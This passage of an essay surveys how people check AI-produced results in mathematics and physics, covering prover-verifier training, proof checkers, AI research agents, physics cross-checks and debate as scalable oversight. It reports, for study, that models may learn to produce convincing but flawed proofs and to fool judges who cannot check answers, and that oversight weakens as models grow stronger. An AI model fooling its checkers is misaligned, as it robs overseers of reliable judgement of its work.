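This kind of training can reduce accuracy, because the helpful prover gets less reward for a correct solution that the verifier can't follow. Suppose one method gives the right answer 90% of the time but the verifier accepts only half of those solutions, while a plainer method is right 70% of the time and the verifier accepts all of its correct solutions. The first earns a reward on 45% of problems and the second on 70%. A model trained this way would learn to prefer the plainer method, even though it gets 30% of problems wrong instead of 10%. At the frontier, the model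 might avoid the unfamiliar ideas that people would most like to learn.

By 2026 developers and users were applying the same division between writing and checking to research mathematics. Castelvecchi describes a Google system called Aletheia, in which one part checks the mathematical text. Price and Barreto used a simpler method, asking ChatGPT to find the mistakes in its own proofs and repeating this until it found none. Such checks miss many errors and report some that don't exist. Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard, says AI models can produce something convincing with a mistake that takes people a long time to find, much as the sneaky prover did.

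All these methods reward or select proofs that a reader will accept as correct, but as with the Navier–Stokes proof, a reader can accept a proof without being able to use its idea elsewhere. Schut and colleagues came closer to measuring that ability when they filtered AlphaZero's concepts by whether a weaker program did better on new positions after studying examples. Developers could similarly reward explanations of proofs by how much they help a student solve a different problem. They would still need to confirm that what helps a program also helps a person.

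### A library of every proof

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, has proposed a thought experiment about a library that holds every proof. Visitors would never have to prove anything, but the library would contain endless proofs of facts like 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3. To find anything worth reading, they would need to know which questions matter, and they would then have to understand the proof.

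Litt is not sceptical about the technology, and told Castelvecchi he was puzzled that AI systems weren't already making big discoveries, given how much mathematics they know. He is concerned partly about how people will use them, and on a podcast from the investment firm a16z he discussed what happens if researchers use AI to avoid thinking instead of to think more deeply. A student who looks up every proof in the library may never acquire the chunks needed to read the harder ones.

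The mathematician David Bessis worries that certified theorems will crowd out insight. This could happen even if every theorem is true and nobody objects to insight. Researchers already have little incentive to reduce research debt by explaining old results, and will have even less if AI makes new ones easy to produce.

Tao divides the work on a mathematical problem into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. AI tools made the first two very fast for problem 1196. Digesting the proof meant relating it to past results and working out where it might lead, and he says this still needs expert human attention. People who have done this work usually share some of what they learned when they write up a proof. They may explain which step was hard, or why a more obvious approach fails.

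Jeremy Avigad, a philosopher and mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, agrees that digestion is part of the purpose of mathematics. He argues in *Mathematical Understanding* (2026) that mathematicians ultimately want understanding as well as true statements, and his epigraph is a remark by Thurston to that effect.

If Tao and Avigad are right, mathematics could need more people as proofs become easier to produce. If each of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October took eight people three weeks to digest, roughly as problem 1196 did, the total would be about 360 person-years of full-time work, at 48 working weeks a year. The assumed time per manuscript is probably too high for many of them, since the eight people had other things to do and not every result deserves such care, and probably too low for the long ones.

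The argument assumes that AI systems will remain poor at explaining their own proofs. If they improve, one mathematician could digest far more than today. Universities might also decide that they don't need to pay for understanding once they can have the theorems without it. To test how much human help is needed, researchers could give some graduate students an AI's own explanation of a new idea and others an explanation by specialists, then ask both groups to solve a related problem without AI.

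## How can people check machine claims that come without a proof?

Mathematicians can use a computer to check an AI's proof before anyone understands it. Most other claims come without a proof that a computer could check. If an AI system recommends a drug, forecasts the climate of 2080 or proposes a theory of gravity, people need another way to find out whether it is right.

For some problems, checking an answer is easier than finding it, and factoring is the standard example. If checking were always easier, people could supervise machines far more capable than themselves.

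### Factors and missing studies

Anyone who can multiply can check the answers of the best factoring machine in the world, without knowing how it works or trusting the company that made it. Finding the two primes that multiply to give 8,633 takes 24 divisions if you try the primes in order, but confirming the answer, 89 and 97, takes one multiplication. The gap widens as the numbers get longer. Multiplying two 100-digit primes by the school method takes about 10,000 one-digit multiplications, which a patient person could finish in a day. Recovering those primes by trying each prime in order would take more than 10⁹⁶ divisions. Mathematicians have much faster methods, but the ones that run on ordinary computers also become impractical for long enough numbers.

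People can check a machine's claim without a proof when the answer contains everything needed to confirm it. A list of search results doesn't contain what is needed to confirm that the search missed nothing. If a doctor asks an AI for every published study of a drug's side effects and gets a list of 40, she can look up all 40 in an afternoon, but she would have to do the search again to find out whether any are missing.

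The claim that a prose proof contains no mistakes has the same problem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that a mathematician wrote with one AI system drafting and another reviewing. A checking program called OSVerify then found a major error. After a repair, three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated the proof. OSVerify also found a mistake in each of eleven OpenAI papers that had passed the company's internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the papers' main conclusions still held. These examples come from OSVerify's developer, who presumably chose cases where it did well.

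Reviews that find no errors, like experts' opinions, are stronger evidence when they are independent. If half of all such drafts contain a fatal error and each review has a 50% chance of catching it, three independent reviews that find nothing lower the chance of a fatal error from 50% to 11%. If all three reviewers would miss the same errors, the chance falls only to 33%.

Long-run predictions are hard to check because their outcomes take so long to arrive. If an AI predicts that a material will stay safe underground for fifty years, engineers can test it for a year, or heat it to speed up its ageing, but neither test fully replaces waiting. They can't easily judge the AI by its record either, because even if it made one such prediction every year, the first couldn't be confirmed for fifty years.

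### Six days on an open question

People also have to judge what matters, such as whether a result is worth publishing or an approach is worth another month of work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on work that depends on such judgement. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, so the agents couldn't find the answers on the web or remember them from training. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is receiving an unfamiliar kind of data.

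For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission. They gave the agent's two papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help. They failed mainly because they gave up on good ideas too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few possible warning signals inside the model and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

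The agents could also send their drafts to AI reviewers. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance, and its reviews included many of the faults that the human experts later described. But these were listed among many minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues think this suggests that judging research may be easier for AI than doing it. But they caution that both papers were bad, so a program that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

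The experiment covered only two questions, and stronger models were in use by the autumn. An agent running on another company's model had failed in similar ways on one of the questions, though. The human graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But ordinary anonymous review is also inconsistent. When the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Kirgis and colleagues got a more careful check from people who had already spent months on the same question and took days over the grading, which is far more work than multiplying two numbers.

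### What experiments and second calculations can settle

In some sciences, an experiment can be almost as convenient a check as multiplication. If a program designs an enzyme to break down a plastic, a chemist can mix the two and see within days whether the plastic breaks down. Biologists test programs that predict the folded shapes of proteins on proteins whose shapes a laboratory has measured but not yet published. The measurement may have taken months, but comparing it with the prediction takes almost no time. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes a laboratory at Yale where Claude controls the laser pulses that hit a rubidium atom and collects the results. Claude can do in one night what would take a person a week, so the laboratory soon finds out if a guess about the best pulse is wrong.

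Other checks are slow or expensive. Einstein's theory of gravity explained a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds per century, but astronomers had known about the drift for decades. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) distinguishes this from a real prediction. The theory also predicted that starlight passing the Sun would bend twice as much as a calculation based on Newton's physics suggested. Astronomers had to wait for a total eclipse in 1919 to test this, four years after Einstein finished the theory. They would still have had to wait for the eclipse if an AI had produced the theory in an afternoon.

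Theorists can sometimes check a calculation without an experiment, by doing it another way. This is why Fleming, Hackett and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community*, recommend the most mathematical part of particle theory as a testing ground for autonomous AI. They also want physicists to build shared tools for validating its results. In early 2026, an OpenAI model worked for 12 hours to prove a formula about gluons, the particles of the strong force. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), four physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it by hand and writing it up. Peter Woit reports in *Some HEP-TH News* that in the autumn, Claude completed a notoriously long calculation in a simplified relative of Yang–Mills theory for one or two thousand dollars. Lance Dixon, a specialist in such calculations,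 already had techniques for validating the result.

Physicists vary in how much they check. *The OPE of lines beyond CFT* (2026) reproduces one set of AI calculations entirely by hand. *AdS Leading Regge Trajectory from String Field Theory* (2026) uses separate software to confirm the AI's work at the first two mass levels. Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, used GPT-6 Astra on a problem outside his usual field. According to Woit's *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Craig and his colleagues proposed tests of the result, but the model that had led the proof also ran them. In *vibe physics*, Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude through a calculation in his own field. He found Claude so sloppy that he needed his expertise to judge the results.

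A second calculation can also disagree with the first. In *Stringy Corrections from Gravity*, Herderschee, Ivo and colleagues (2026) extended an earlier approach to calculate small corrections that string theory makes to two models. In one model, their method reproduced a known result. In the other, a relative of Yang–Mills theory, their result differed by about 20% from published computer simulations, which is more than the simulations' stated uncertainties allow. The agreement in the first model is a reason to trust the method, but someone still has to find out whether the mistake in the second is in the calculation or the simulations. Even perfect agreement would show only that the physicists had worked out the theory's consequences correctly, not that nature follows string theory.

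### A theory with nothing to measure

Many theories of quantum gravity, which would combine Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics, have no practical experimental test. In November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works for OpenAI, proposed such a theory in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026). Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra helped with some of the calculations and proofs over several months.

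Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* explains Chandrasekaran's approach. He considers two events, one after the other, and the region between the light spreading out from the first and the light converging on the second. He works out the classical physics of this region from its boundary and only then applies quantum rules. Among other results, he gets a finite answer for the creation and destruction of a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, where the usual approximation method gives infinity. He also recovers the well-known formula for a black hole's entropy, according to which the entropy equals a quarter of the black hole's surface area in suitable units.

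The entropy formula is weaker evidence than it may seem, because physicists have known it since the 1970s and people who build theories of quantum gravity aim to reproduce it. In terms of Goldman's rule for weighing opinions, if a wrong theory is almost as likely as the right one to give the formula, getting it hardly changes the odds that a theory is right.

Readers could still look for faults in the argument. Xataka notes that the theory describes only empty space, that one step is labelled heuristic in a footnote, and that nobody can currently measure anything the theory predicts. A critic cited in *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) objects to how the paper treats a basic principle of Einstein's theory, that the laws of physics don't depend on the choice of coordinates. The paper takes this principle as an axiom without showing that any consistent theory satisfies all its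 axioms. Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, wrote that the paper solved none of the serious problems. He also had Claude review it, and the model listed more than ten faults, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. Oppenheim has a rival theory, so an outsider can't take his verdict as neutral.

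Faults like these could rule out the theory without any experiment. But if Chandrasekaran fixed them all, he would have shown only that the theory was consistent, and as Science 2.0 points out, a consistent theory can describe a universe that isn't ours. Physicists already have several candidate theories and no evidence to choose between them, and AI can add more much faster than anyone can test them.

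### Two AIs and a layperson

AI companies train models partly by rewarding answers that people approve of, so if people can't check the answers, a model may learn to fool them. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of judging systems that are more capable than the judges. To test such a method, they need questions that the judges can't answer but someone else can. Specialist questions work when the judges are laypeople. The laypeople answer them with help from AI, and the researchers compare their answers with the correct ones. The questions in GPQA suit this purpose because skilled people from other fields mostly got them wrong.

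In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue for opposite answers while a person decides which is right. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Debate can also save the judge work. Suppose a conclusion rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level then has a million claims. If the opposing AI picks the most doubtful claim at each level, the judge follows a single path down and has to examine only the claim at the end.

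*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed early results on debate. In 2022 short debates didn't help people answer questions about a long text they couldn't read in full. In 2023 and 2024 debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. A 2024 study found that when debaters lacked that advantage, AI judges often did about as well by answering the questions directly. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debates about COVID-19 claims on people with differing beliefs about the disease. After the debates, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, while AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds were right 78.5% of the time.

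Carro and colleagues asked 507 people about ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know much about. On the topic of supersonic aircraft, for example, a participant might have to decide whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for the planes or only supported exploratory research. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. For some participants, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued, one for the true statement and one for the false, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. Other participants questioned a single adviser that the researchers had told to defend one of the statements.

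| What people did | Correct before | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one AI adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Read a debate | 41% | 58% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it in a group | 52% | 62% |
| Read a debate, then voted, with confident votes counting more | 46% | 65% |

The vote results come from a new analysis of answers from the people who read debates, and the last row gives the accuracy of whole groups. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, since the people who took part were already 63% accurate after the debate.

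The improvement from 41% to 58% was statistically significant, but guessing would give 50%. The debate readers started well below that, so some could have improved just by guessing again. They finished nine points ahead of the people with one adviser, a gap that could easily arise by chance in groups of around a hundred. The experiment is encouraging evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but it doesn't show that laypeople can reliably judge specialist questions.

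The single adviser was also easy to beat because it defended the false statement half the time, so someone who always believed it would have scored 50%. In ordinary use, an AI gives the answer it rates as most likely. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies that used this more realistic comparison, and people with extra assistance did no better overall than people who simply consulted the model. According to the paper, no known public test with human judges and a leading model had shown any oversight method to be better than consulting the model. A good adviser is hard to improve on. If a model is right on 90% of questions with two possible answers, a person who overrules it in some cases does better only if the model is wrong in more than half of those cases.

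AI judges would be cheaper than people, but some did better with debate and others did worse. In the experiments of Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could have been chance. Carro and colleagues also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

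### When nobody knows the answer

All these experiments depend on an answer key. Without one, judges can still hear a debate and reach a verdict, but nobody can measure how often they are right. Researchers would have to assume that a method that works on questions specialists can answer also works on questions they can't.

Debate may be less reliable at the frontier. In the debates about supersonic aircraft, one of the two statements was true, and the relevant facts were probably in the debaters' training data. At the frontier, both candidate answers may be wrong, and two copies of a model may make the same mistake. The short path through a million claims also works only if the critic can locate the flaw. If a false conclusion depends on one bad claim at the bottom and neither debater can identify it, a critic who picks at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. The judge would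 see a long argument in which every claim she examined was sound.

The size of the gap in ability between the AI and its judge also matters. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study of oversight in four games, one of them a hunt for hidden flaws in computer code. Debate did best at a given gap, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. A method that works when the AI is slightly ahead of the judge may therefore fail when it is far ahead.

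Even experts' answer keys can be wrong. The News International reports that a Yale-led team re-examined 250 model answers that had been marked wrong on physics tests. Only 12 contained physics errors. Many of the others were marked wrong because the question was ambiguous, the reference answer was incorrect or the grader had rejected a correct solution. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements and didn't have specialists verify them. Physicists can fix a bad question once they notice it, but they notice it partly because they know the physics.

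Researchers could narrow the problem by asking judges for verdicts on questions that are open now but will have answers later. Judges could assess a prediction before the experiment is run, or a prose proof before anyone formalises it. That would test oversight on questions no human expert could answer at the time, but it would leave out claims that nobody ever manages to check, which may be the hardest.

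### Trusting a process nobody can follow

People may have reason to trust a machine even if they can't follow how it reached a claim. The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the idea of epistemic opacity, which *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) explains. A system is epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether its results deserve belief. A program may therefore be opaque to a doctor who uses it but not to the engineer who wrote it. Humphreys calls a system essentially opaque to people who couldn't learn everything relevant about it, given their limited time, money and computing power.

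Anyone with a copy of a neural network can read every number in it and repeat every calculation, so *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) accepts that the network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense. But no programmer chose the procedure those numbers carry out. The network developed it during training, so someone can know every number and still have no idea what the network has learned about proteins or galaxies.

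Durán and Formanek argue in *Grounds for trust* (2019) that people can reasonably believe the results of an opaque method if it is reliable. Doctors did something similar with aspirin, which they prescribed for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. But people can judge reliability only from cases someone has checked. If a network was right about 950 of 1,000 proteins, biologists have good reason to believe its result for a similar protein, and less reason for one unlike any of the thousand. There is no such record of checked cases for quantum gravity.

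Philosophers disagree about whether reliable but opaque methods can also give scientists understanding. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes two arguments that they can. Emily Sullivan thinks the obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to its subject, rather than the model's complexity. Suppose a network predicts from photographs which moles are cancerous. Doctors already know that cancer changes how a mole looks, so they can use the network to learn which changes matter. Scientists would have no such knowledge to rely on with a network built to predict people's honesty from photographs, even if they could read the program line by line. Helen Meskhidze argues that cosmologists gain understanding from machine learning when they use it alongside simulations of how matter moves under gravity.

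Both arguments are convincing for cases where people already understand much of the subject. Cosmologists know the physics in their simulations, so a network that quickly reproduces the results can show them how the universe would differ if it contained more matter. The cosmologists learn something about the universe without knowing what happens inside the network. It is less clear what they would learn from a network that found a pattern nobody could state or connect to known physics. They might use it to predict where galaxies will cluster without being able to explain why.

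Logan Wright, who teaches a course at Yale on AI in physics research, expects AI will soon design an experiment people can't understand. Suppose an AI found a sequence of laser pulses that put an atom into a desired state every time. Physicists could repeat the sequence and measure the result, which would be enough by Durán and Formanek's standard to believe it works. To understand why it works, they would have to find which features of the pulses mattered, perhaps by changing one at a time.
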